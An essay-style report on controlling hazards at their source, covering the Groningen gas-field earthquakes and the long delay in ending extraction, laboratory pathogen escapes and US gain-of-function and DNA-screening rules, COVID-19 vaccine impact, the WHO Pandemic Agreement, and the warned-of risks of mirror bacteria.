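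On 16 August 2012 a magnitude 3.6 earthquake struck near the village of Huizinge. Damage claims rose from tens or hundreds a year to thousands. Two employees of the mining regulator, State Supervision of Mines (SodM), then reanalysed the data using only earthquakes from the Groningen field, whereas KNMI had included those from other gas fields. They concluded that the data could not support any upper limit on earthquake magnitude. In January 2013 SodM warned of possible casualties and advised cutting production as far and as fast as was realistic.

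The minister of Economic Affairs, Henk Kamp, ordered more studies instead. That year the field produced 54 billion cubic metres of gas, considerably more than in the years before.

### Ten years to turn off the gas

The government reduced production in steps, often after another earthquake or a court ruling.

| Date | Decision or event | Billion cubic metres a year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2013 | Average under a ten-year cap | 42.5 |
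| 2013 | Actual production | 54 |
| 2014 | First yearly cap | 42.5 |
| November 2015 | The Council of State, the highest administrative court, lowers the limit | 27 |
| 2017 | The same court rejects the minister's plan for the next five years | 21.6 (planned) |
| 2018 | After a magnitude 3.4 earthquake at Zeerijp, the cabinet decides to stop by 2030 | Under 12 by 2022 |
| 2019 | After another of magnitude 3.4, at Westerwijtwerd, it brings the end of regular production forward to 2022 | |
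| October 2022 | Cap for the final year | 2.8 |
| 1 October 2023 | Production ends | 0 |
| 19 April 2024 | The field closes permanently by law | 0 |

The earthquakes became less frequent as production fell. SodM's 2026 report on safety in the province, *Staat van de veiligheid i.v.m. voormalige gaswinning Groningen-gasveld*, describes a steady decline in both the total number of earthquakes and the number of strong ones. Nationally, KNMI counted 58 earthquakes due to human activity in 2022, 50 in 2023, 42 in 2024 and 35 by mid-December 2025, according to Particle.news' *KNMI Confirms Magnitude 2.0 Quake Near Woudbloem in Groningen* (2025). Most such earthquakes occur in Groningen.

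Cutting gas extraction was expensive. The state's total gas revenue fell from €15.3 billion in 2013 to €3.2 billion in 2017. Production at Groningen fell by only somewhat more than half in that time, so lower gas prices must explain part of the drop. Today in the Markets' *Dutch gasfield that caused earthquakes earned oil majors billions* (2023) puts the gas still underground at about 450 billion cubic metres. At 20 cents per cubic metre, a typical wholesale price in the 2010s, that gas would be worth about €90 billion before costs, and several times as much at 2022 prices.

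The cap of 2.8 billion cubic metres took effect during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when other European countries were struggling to secure gas. The Netherlands kept to its plan even then, which suggests that it could have managed with much less Groningen gas years earlier.

### Why production continued for so long

The parliamentary inquiry took evidence from residents, ministers and executives. Its main conclusion was that everyone in charge had structurally ignored the interests of the people of Groningen. Most of the reasons it gave concerned money.

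The state and the oil companies ran the Groningen field as partners, and the only aim they ever wrote into their agreements was to maximize its value. The field earned the state about €363 billion in 60 years. From 2010, the partnership's sales company, GasTerra, treated the production cap as a sales target and paid bonuses for getting close to it. Its supervisory board, which included a government representative, rated its 2013 sales performance ten out of ten.

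Kamp proposed a cap of 40 billion cubic metres for 2014. The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, insisted on more because of the budget, and they settled on 42.5 billion. The year was warm and demand was low. Kamp then reminded GasTerra how much the budget depended on the planned revenue, and the company looked for extra customers.

Ministers defended high production as necessary for security of supply, so that homes could be heated in a cold winter. They had reason to, because Groningen gas contains less energy than most other gas, and boilers in the Netherlands and parts of Germany, Belgium and France could not simply switch. But engineers can make higher-energy gas suitable by adding nitrogen. In November 2012 GasTerra told the ministry that production could fall by about 20 billion cubic metres a year, to 27 billion, without endangering supply. Civil servants did not tell Kamp, and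 the following year the field produced twice those 27 billion cubic metres. In 2016 the government postponed a €500 million nitrogen plant that would have made later cuts easier. The oil companies had lobbied against the plant because they feared that some of their gas would stay in the ground.

The committee of inquiry calls the security-of-supply argument a "smokescreen". That seems fair for the years after 2012, since every cut the regulator recommended turned out to be feasible. The argument would have been stronger against stopping extraction immediately in 2013, but the regulator never asked for that.

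The Ministry of Economic Affairs was responsible for gas revenue, energy supply and the safety of residents. Some of its civil servants also sat on the partnership's boards, and until 2017 NAM helped write the minister's answers to questions from parliament. SodM was supposed to provide a check, but it had no independent way to work out how much gas the country needed.

Civil liability did little to restrain the companies either. NAM had to pay for any damage it caused, but for decades the claims amounted to a tiny fraction of its income, and until the end of 2016 residents had to prove that an earthquake had caused the cracks in their homes. NAM sometimes spent more on contesting a claim than the claim was worth. Criminal law was more effective. In 2017 a court ordered an investigation into whether NAM was criminally liable, and Shell and ExxonMobil soon asked the state to impose a legal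 duty to extract gas, so that they would no longer be responsible.

### Strengthening the houses

The effort to strengthen buildings began in 2013. The aim is for nobody to face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying because a building, or part of one such as a chimney, collapses in an earthquake. To meet this standard, a house only has to stand long enough in a strong earthquake for people to get out, even if it is unusable afterwards.

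More than 150,000 buildings stand in the earthquake area, and calculations show that most of them are safe enough. The government has placed 27,826 addresses in the programme for individual assessment. SodM gives their status in February 2026:

| Status | Addresses |
|---|---|
| Met the standard without any work | 11,446 |
| Strengthened or rebuilt | 7,318 |
| Still need strengthening | at least 8,236 |
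| Not yet assessed, or closed for other reasons | about 820 |

After 13 years, builders have finished work on fewer than half of the addresses that need it. They completed 1,436 in 2025, although a plan from that February had scheduled 2,195. At the 2025 rate, the rest would take almost six more years. Until 2024 the goal was to finish in 2028, but the official estimate is now between 2030 and 2032. In 2026 the Dutch government agreed, in reply to a member of parliament, that progress was still far too slow.

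Some of the delay is technical, because engineers need to know both how the ground will shake and how each house will respond, and many houses need their own calculations. But much of it was avoidable. NAM led the work at first and mostly replaced dangerous chimneys. Responsibility then passed through several organizations, which switched between treating single houses and whole neighbourhoods. At NAM's insistence, the government issued five versions of the building standard in six years, so inspectors sometimes had to assess the same house again. Work on schools went much better because their owners and several ministries pooled their money and replaced or strengthened many of them fairly quickly.

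The total cost is hard to separate from the cost of repairing damage. *Parliamentary inquiry into natural gas extraction Groningen*, an encyclopedia article, reports that the cabinet set aside €13 billion in 2023 for repairs and for its "debt of honor" to the region, which is under 4% of what the state earned from the field. Such figures don't include the disruption to residents. Families may have to move out during the work, and some houses have to be demolished. Nationaal Coördinator Groningen's *Samen Groningen versterken*, the 2025 annual report of the agency in charge, reports that residents' average satisfaction fell to 4.7 out of 10.

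By the end of 2022 residents had filed more than 267,000 damage reports, 85,000 of them for repeated damage. Since 2016, surveys by the University of Groningen have linked the problems to poorer health, especially among people whose homes were damaged more than once. Research on school pupils in 2025 found that the consequences of damage weighed more heavily on them than experiencing an earthquake. These are correlations, but they fit what residents told the inquiry about years of paperwork and waiting. Another study found that people regained some trust and felt more positive about the future once their homes had been strengthened.

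The decision to stop extraction also slowed the strengthening of houses. Eric Wiebes, who became minister in 2017, expected that ending production would shrink the programme to about 3,000 houses, and he partly halted it while experts recalculated the risk. Engineering firms and builders took other work. By mid-2019, 26,000 homes were again waiting for inspection. Cutting production had reduced the hazard, but people who were still in danger waited longer for protection because the minister expected the risk to fall.

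### Earthquakes since the field closed

On 14 November 2025, more than two years after production ended, a magnitude 3.4 earthquake struck near Zeerijp. NL Times' *3.4 magnitude earthquake near Delfzijl* (2025) ranks it as the third strongest in Groningen's history. Läslo Evers, a seismologist at KNMI, explained that extraction had left stress underground, which the faults still release occasionally. Pressure also varies across the field. The inquiry expected earthquakes to continue for decades, and noted that coal mines in the province of Limburg were still causing damage almost 50 years after the last one closed.

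SodM counted seven earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more in 2025, roughly the level at which people can feel them, while NL Times reports six in 2024. The strongest in the province so far in 2026 appears to be one of magnitude 2.8 near Zandeweer on 21 August (DutchNews, *Earthquake of 2.8 shakes northern Groningen*, 2026). A magnitude 3.0 earthquake in March came from a different gas field, Eleveld, in Drenthe. AardbevingNL's *Overzicht van Nederlandse aardbevingen*, which includes earthquakes too weak to feel, lists 24 in the province of Groningen by 27 November 2026, compared with 39 in all of 2025. KNMI recorded another, of magnitude 1.7, near Loppersum on 1 December.

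Whether strong earthquakes have become as rare as the falling numbers suggest is less certain. Seismologists estimate how many earthquakes, N, reach at least magnitude M with a simple formula:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here *a* reflects the overall level of activity, and *b* determines how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases. If *b* is 1, an earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more is 100 times rarer than one of magnitude 1.5 or more. If *b* is 0.8, it is only about 40 times rarer. So if the number of earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more in an area fell from 100 to 40 while *b* fell from 1 to 0.8, the area could still expect about one of magnitude 3.5 or more.

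Gulia and Wiemer (2026), in *Confirming b-value spatial variations in Groningen gas field using machine-learning-derived seismic data*, found that the b-value, which measures how common small earthquakes are relative to large ones, has continued to fall. In their calculation of the probability of larger earthquakes, this offsets the decline in seismic activity. SodM, the Dutch mining regulator, says instead that the chance of a strong earthquake has dropped sharply since production ended. The Zeerijp earthquake cannot settle the disagreement, since SodM considered it strong but not unexpected. On either view, there is good reason to finish strengthening the houses, and SodM itself concludes that Groningen is not yet safe.

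A lasting closure also needs political support. NL Times reported that the right-wing party JA21 introduced a bill in March 2026 to keep the gas fields available as strategic reserves. The Dutch government (2026) has since ruled out resuming extraction at Groningen.

### The five questions in Groningen

The source of the earthquakes was unusually simple to control because a single operator extracted the gas and the state could order it to stop. This did not require monitoring the public or negotiating a treaty. It was still difficult because the state was also the operator's partner and received most of the money from the gas.

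The Netherlands gave up a great deal of revenue when it ended gas production in Groningen, but it could heat its homes with other gas. Protection was possible in principle, because engineers know how to strengthen houses, but the work took so long that the government ended production before builders had finished half of it.

The faults do not respond to stronger buildings. People did respond, as when officials paused the strengthening because they expected fewer earthquakes.

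Recovery was always possible because the damage was local and the rest of the country could pay for repairs, so the Dutch had time to correct their mistakes. They began to reconsider gas production after the Huizinge earthquake of 2012, decided to end it after the Zeerijp earthquake of 2018, and brought the end date forward after the Westerwijtwerd earthquake of 2019.

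## Laboratory and engineered pathogens

Pathogens are harder to control at their source than gas extraction in Groningen, which the Dutch state could end by ordering one company to stop. Laboratories in many countries handle dangerous pathogens, and an infection that escapes from any of them can travel around the world, while the damage in Groningen never spread far beyond the province. Many epidemics also start when a virus passes from animals to people outside a laboratory, so even perfect control of research would leave much of the hazard.

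### Outbreaks that began in laboratories

Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 70 reported escapes between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 caused illness in the community and 29 caused deaths. The true number of escapes is probably higher, because the people responsible have reasons to keep quiet. Anthrax that escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed 66 people by the official count. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and it was 13 years before a Russian president admitted the accident.

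An influenza virus may also have escaped from a laboratory, and if it did, it spread further than any other escape. H1N1, one of the main types of human influenza, disappeared in 1957. It reappeared in north-eastern China in May 1977 and soon spread to the Soviet Union and then the rest of the world. It mostly infected people under about 21, who had never been exposed to it. Their illness was generally mild, and estimates of the global death toll vary widely.

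The H1N1 influenza strain that appeared in 1977 was almost identical to samples from 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so the strain would have changed a great deal if it had circulated unnoticed for twenty years. According to *The re-emergence of H1N1 influenza virus in 1977* (2010), it lacked decades of evolution, which suggests that someone had kept it in a freezer.

There is strong evidence that the 1977 H1N1 epidemic did not have a natural origin, but it doesn't show who released the virus or how. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, conclude that the epidemic was "probably not a natural event" and treat a laboratory accident as one of several possible explanations. Both they and *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* also consider a trial of a live vaccine, which contains weakened virus. Many of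 the 1977 samples had a trait typical of such vaccines, though others did not. Dhawan and colleagues present an accidental release during laboratory work as established, but the evidence doesn't support that much certainty.

They also think it plausible that a Chinese or Soviet vaccine facility revived the old strain in response to the 1976 outbreak of swine influenza at Fort Dix, an American army base. If so, an attempt to make people less vulnerable to influenza started a pandemic.

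The evidence for a laboratory origin is much firmer in the Birmingham smallpox case. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, caught the disease. *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023* reports that she died on 11 September and that her mother also caught it but survived. Smallpox was no longer circulating anywhere, and a group at the medical school was working with the virus, so there is no serious alternative to a laboratory origin.

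How the virus reached Parker is less clear. Mark Pallen's book on the case proposes a new explanation forty years later, according to a review by Mortimer (2018). The research group had little money and unsuitable rooms. It was studying pox viruses so that scientists could identify any new one that appeared after smallpox was gone. Mortimer thinks the group should already have abandoned this work.

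The risk depends on how many laboratories do dangerous work and how careful each one is. Suppose 100 laboratories each have a 0.1% chance per year of releasing a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The chance of at least one such release in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Halving either the number of laboratories or the accident rate in each would reduce it to about 4.9%. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has reliable rates for the laboratories that matter most.

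### American rules on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new properties, often to learn which natural changes would make it more dangerous. The dispute over it began with bird flu. In the early 2000s the H5N1 virus killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Two laboratories then produced versions that spread more easily among mammals, hoping to help health officials recognize such a change in nature. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts how an American advisory board asked the laboratories to delay publication while it considered whether terrorists could use the details. Influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which lasted more than eight months.

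The American government has since changed its rules several times.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | The government pauses funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| December 2017 | It lifts the pause and reviews proposals case by case |
| May 2024 | It issues a broader policy on risky research and enhanced pathogens |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 suspends federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function |
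| July 2026 | A new policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of outcome |

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving outcomes such as easier transmission, resistance to vaccines or treatments, a wider range of hosts or the return of an extinct pathogen, if the result could also seriously harm society. It also bans creating mirror bacteria, which would consist of mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules.

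Earlier rules relied more on lists of pathogens. The new policy covers any biological agent, and researchers must judge what their experiment might produce. This lets officials act on a danger that nobody thought to list, but scientists will find it harder to predict whether the rules apply to them. If an experiment might lead to one of the seven outcomes, a single independent board must review it, within 90 days if possible, before an agency can fund it. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

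The ban works only through federal funding. Institutions that receive it must watch for and report dangerous research that others fund, but according to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. The policy also ends American funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", though their governments can still pay for the same work themselves.

According to *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, the suspensions of 2025 continue until agencies have published their guidance under the new policy and set up the review board. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees.

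The suspensions have affected some research that seems unlikely to cause a pandemic. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Some antibody studies also stopped. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told the outlet that the new policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, the biosecurity researcher who co-wrote the 2015 paper on the 1977 influenza, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

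ASM (formerly the American Society for Microbiology) objected that a ban would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. That would also address the hazard near its source, by making a release less likely without ending the research.

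NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend biosafety rules, which now concentrate on genetically engineered material, to all biohazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. The Birmingham case supports this broader approach because researchers there were keeping a natural virus, and a rule against making pathogens more dangerous would not have stopped them.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

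Many biologists buy synthetic DNA from specialized companies, which can check orders even from people who never apply for grants and so are beyond research funders' influence. In 2002 scientists synthesized poliovirus chemically, which showed that guarding stored samples would not be enough. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s for companies to use voluntarily.

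Suppliers that screen orders for synthetic genetic material compare each order with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also check who the customer is. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the American health department, recommends that everyone involved keep records and that suppliers confirm that anyone who receives such a sequence has a legitimate use for it.

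On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced voluntary standards with a requirement that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, these suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory.

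The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Like the rules on gain-of-function research, it covers only those who take federal money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organization, notes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that private laboratories and companies can still buy from any supplier. Responsible suppliers therefore compete with others that save money by skipping the checks. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market, whereas car manufacturers and the Groningen oil companies fought regulation. Two bills are before Congress. In June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for compulsory screening.

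British guidance of October 2024 recommended similar checks but did not require them. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and member states must approve before it becomes law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements may spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

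There appears to be no reliable public count of how many suppliers screen. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members commit to screening, has said its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. But many suppliers could still be outside the group, since one large company can have as much capacity as dozens of small ones. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, so the present share is presumably lower. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests, since a company can screen every order and still do it badly.

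### Protecting people from any outbreak

Screening and research rules target particular ways people could cause an outbreak. Cleaner air, masks, disease surveillance and vaccines can help against any outbreak, including one that starts in an animal market.

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Measures that work independently multiply. Suppose that R is 2.5, that cleaner air prevents 30% of infections, that masks prevent 30% of the remainder, and that early testing and isolation prevent 25% of what is then left:

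2.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.75 ≈ 0.92

The outbreak would die out, but only with all three measures in place. If R were 5, the same measures would slow the outbreak's growth but not stop it, because R would still be about 1.8.

Surveillance gives people time to use these defences. Doctors can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can test sewage for traces of pathogens. If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier means starting the response with an eighth as many cases. Secrecy after a laboratory accident does so much harm partly because it delays detection.

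Respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles, can protect nurses and other essential workers before anyone has identified the pathogen. They need to be stockpiled in advance because a pandemic raises demand everywhere at once. Ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet lamps can make indoor air cleaner and, once installed, need almost no effort from the people in the room, which is what Haddon wanted from safety measures. But installing them in enough buildings would take years, and they do little against diseases that spread by touch, food or insects.

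### What COVID-19 vaccines achieved

Vaccines usually arrive after an outbreak has begun, so their value depends heavily on speed. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Britain authorized the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December, which was extraordinarily fast by historical standards. The first dose outside a clinical trial followed on 8 December.

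Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths vaccines prevented during that first year in 185 countries and territories. They fitted a model of each country's epidemic to its recorded deaths, then ran the model again without vaccines. They did this once with officially reported COVID-19 deaths and once with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected. Excess deaths probably give a better picture, because many countries missed a large share of their COVID-19 deaths.

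| | Reported deaths | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the year without vaccines (modelled) | 18.1 million | 31.4 million |
| Deaths that vaccines prevented | 14.4 million | 19.8 million |
| Deaths that happened anyway | 3.7 million | 11.6 million |
| All deaths from the start of the pandemic to 8 December 2021 | 5.5 million | 18.0 million |

Vaccines prevented an estimated 63% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred that year, based on excess deaths. About four fifths of the people saved were vaccinated and protected directly by the vaccine. Slower spread and less crowded hospitals saved the rest.

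These numbers are probably too high in one respect. Watson and colleagues assumed that the virus would have spread at the same underlying rate without vaccines, but governments would probably have kept restrictions for longer, and frightened people would have stayed at home. The study leaves out China. Still, any correction seems unlikely to make the benefit small.

Of the 18.0 million people who died, about 6.4 million died before the first vaccine dose and 11.6 million died after it. A faster vaccine might have saved many of those 6.4 million. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development, aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days, which would have meant a vaccine in April 2020.

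But nearly twice as many people died during the year when vaccines existed. Factories could not supply everyone at once, wealthy countries bought a large share of the doses, and some people refused them. By the end of that year, about 69% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with less than 4% in low-income countries. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each had vaccinated 20% of its population, the international target. Developing a vaccine within 100 days would leave much of this problem unsolved.

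### Is it cheaper to prevent pandemics?

The best-known cost comparison concerns spillover, the passing of viruses from animals to people. *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics* (Bernstein, Ando and colleagues, 2022) considers measures such as reducing deforestation, regulating the wildlife trade and watching for new viruses where people and animals meet. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where the lead author works, prevention would cost about $20 billion a year, while new viral diseases from animals cause at least $350 billion a year in lost lives and another $212 billion in direct economic losses.

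Those figures compare the cost of prevention with all losses, including those it would not prevent. Counting only the value of lives saved, the measures would pay for themselves if they prevented about 6% of deaths. This seems achievable, but the yearly death toll used in the calculation is controversial. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, a critique of the study, points out that including the 1918 influenza pandemic raises the yearly average almost tenfold. Most of those deaths occurred before antibiotics, which would now save many people who develop bacterial pneumonia after influenza.

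Without the 1918 pandemic, the value of lost lives would be only about $35 billion to $40 billion a year, if it fell in proportion. Prevention would then have to stop more than half of the deaths to pay for itself through lives saved, or far fewer if it also avoided the economic losses. But leaving out the worst pandemic on record is a poor way to estimate the cost of severe pandemics. The result depends mostly on how often a pandemic as severe as the one in 1918 will happen, which one century of data cannot establish.

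*Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* cites another comparison, which it attributes to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, that puts prevention at $10.3 billion to $11.5 billion a year and management at $30.1 billion. Prevention has the smaller budget, but we can't tell which is better value without knowing how many deaths each would avert. *Prevention of zoonotic spillover* argues that international funding gives too little priority to prevention at the source, compared with detecting and responding to human disease.

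The case for preventing spillover applies only partly to laboratories. Protecting forests also stores carbon and preserves wildlife, so it benefits society even if no pandemic would have occurred, whereas restricting research stops some experiments that might have led to better treatments. Economists can use the long record of spillovers to estimate their frequency, but an engineered pandemic has no precedent. A terrorist may also look for a way around research restrictions, while no one is trying to defeat a forest reserve.

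In other ways, laboratories are easier to control. Far fewer people work with the most dangerous pathogens than hunt, farm or clear land near wild animals, and governments already fund and license much of this laboratory work. No comparable study seems to have put a monetary value on the deaths that research rules or DNA screening would prevent, or on the discoveries they would delay.

### The disagreement over priorities

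Supporters of stronger controls at the source can point out that COVID-19 killed about 18 million people in two years despite the fastest vaccine programme in history. A pathogen designed to resist vaccines and treatments could be worse. Defences would then have to improve during the outbreak, while hospitals and factories lost staff to the disease. If defences could achieve so little, the best remaining option would be to make a release less likely.

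Gronvall accepts that DNA screening is necessary but calls it only one measure among many. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), she wants more resources for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, whether the next pandemic is natural or man-made. Her argument is strong if natural pandemics remain the more frequent danger, because this spending would save lives even if nobody ever released an engineered pathogen. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the same outlet that the American screening policy would make misuse harder, though he thinks it should also cover privately funded researchers.

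Defence may also discourage attacks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on American biosecurity, builds its framework around this idea and combines prevention with detection, response and resilience. However, deterrence does not prevent accidents.

Considering accidents and attacks separately resolves much of the disagreement. Laboratory staff do not want to release a pathogen, so safety rules, inspections and a ban on a few very risky experiments can serve their own interests. The case for such a ban is strong when an experiment could start a pandemic and its likely benefit is small or could be obtained more safely. The case is much weaker for research on tuberculosis. Rules for funded scientists do little to stop a determined attacker. Screening covers more people and will become more important if AI gives more of them the necessary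 knowledge, but it is unlikely to stop every attacker.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

World Health Organization (WHO) members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. Under the agreement, countries should address hazards at their source by reducing the risk of spillover from animals and managing biological risks in laboratories so that pathogens don't escape or reach people who would misuse them. To reduce vulnerability, countries should improve surveillance, strengthen health systems, spread vaccine production across more regions and share the products more fairly. The source obligations are fairly general, and they leave each government to decide which experiments its scientists may do.

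The most contentious part is an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries that detect a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. This responds to the unequal distribution of COVID-19 vaccines.

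Governments missed the May 2026 deadline for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, lists several basic questions still open after the September 2026 round, including which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. After two weeks of talks in Geneva that November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

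The agreement does not bind any country yet. Countries cannot sign it until they adopt the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it. The United States, which has some of the strictest rules on dangerous research, has left WHO.

Sharing samples and sequences quickly reduces vulnerability by helping developers make vaccines sooner, but every additional laboratory that receives a dangerous pathogen is another place from which it could escape. Shared biosafety standards would reduce that risk without delaying vaccine development.

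### The five questions for pathogens

Many institutions, and possibly a few individuals, can create this hazard. Governments can control laboratories that depend on public money or licences. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can help stop many of the others by screening orders, but this safeguard is incomplete while screening remains optional for much of the market.

The potential benefits vary enormously between experiments. A narrow ban would sacrifice little if officials could define it well, but the American suspensions show how easily a ban can extend to ordinary medical research.

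People can be partly protected. In their first year, COVID-19 vaccines prevented most of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred, but they came too late, or in too small a quantity, for millions of people. Cleaner air and stored respirators would help in the months before a vaccine is ready.

Viruses can escape immunity through natural evolution, as the COVID-19 variants did, and an attacker could also plan for known defences. Relying on a single vaccine or drug is therefore risky.

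Humanity has recovered from every pandemic so far, including that of 1918, and could probably recover from most laboratory accidents. That record is less reassuring about a pathogen built to kill as many people as possible. Prevention at the source should take priority for the few experiments that could create such a pathogen, but better defences are worth building even if no laboratory ever has another accident.

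## Mirror bacteria

A mirror bacterium would be a living cell whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. Nobody has made one, and most estimates put the technology at least ten years away. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) asked that nobody ever try to make one. Some of them had once hoped to do so, but they concluded that medicines, crop protection and laboratory containment would all be inadequate.

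Natural epidemics would continue even if every laboratory closed, but the hazard from mirror bacteria will exist only if people make them. They could not come from nature, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

### Why natural defences might fail

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but one cannot take the other's place. All known life uses the same set of forms, with almost all left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed DNA. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms.

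On its own, a mirror bacterium would function as well as its natural counterpart. Differences would appear when it met other living things, because their defences depend on molecules fitting together.

The immune system first detects bacteria when receptors on its cells bind to particular shapes, and most mirror shapes would not fit. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain that slower defences, including antibodies, might not make up for this, because they normally depend on a signal from the first defences and on immune cells cutting up the invader's proteins, which the cells would struggle to do. Experiments support this, since mirror proteins resist cutting and do not reliably lead to antibodies.

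Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and healthy people clear them without noticing. A mirror bacterium might instead keep multiplying, which could kill even without a toxin. Cooper and Sweere compare this with two kinds of rare genetic disorder that each disable part of the immune system and kill 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably evade more immune defences than either disorder disables, though the comparison is imperfect. Animals and plants recognize bacteria in similar ways, so they could be vulnerable too.

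Outside the body, bacteria die most often from infection by viruses called phages. Phages could not reproduce in a mirror cell because it could not read their genes. Single-celled predators might swallow a mirror bacterium but would have trouble digesting it.

Mirror bacteria would also have a serious disadvantage, because much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. Cooper and Sweere expect this to slow their growth without starving them. For example, if 1,000 ordinary bacteria in a pond produce 500 new cells a day and lose 500 to predators and other causes, their number stays the same. If 1,000 mirror bacteria produced only 100 new cells a day but lost 50, they would increase by 5% a day and double in about two weeks. If they lost 100, they would not increase. Nobody can measure either rate directly, because mirror bacteria do not exist.

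### The 2024 warning

The paper appeared in *Science* in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors worked in nine countries, including China, India and the United States. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* names the Nobel laureates Gregory Winter and Jack Szostak among them, as well as Craig Venter, who helped sequence the human genome. Kate Adamala, the first author, had worked towards creating a mirror cell.

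George Church, another author, had promoted the idea in *Regenesis*, his book with Ed Regis. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, they proposed that mirror life could be safe because it would not interact with other life. The 2024 paper draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same property, because organisms that cannot interact with mirror bacteria cannot stop them. Most of its authors say they were sceptical of the danger at first. Scientists have little reason to exaggerate the risks of something they wanted to build, so their change of mind deserves some weight.

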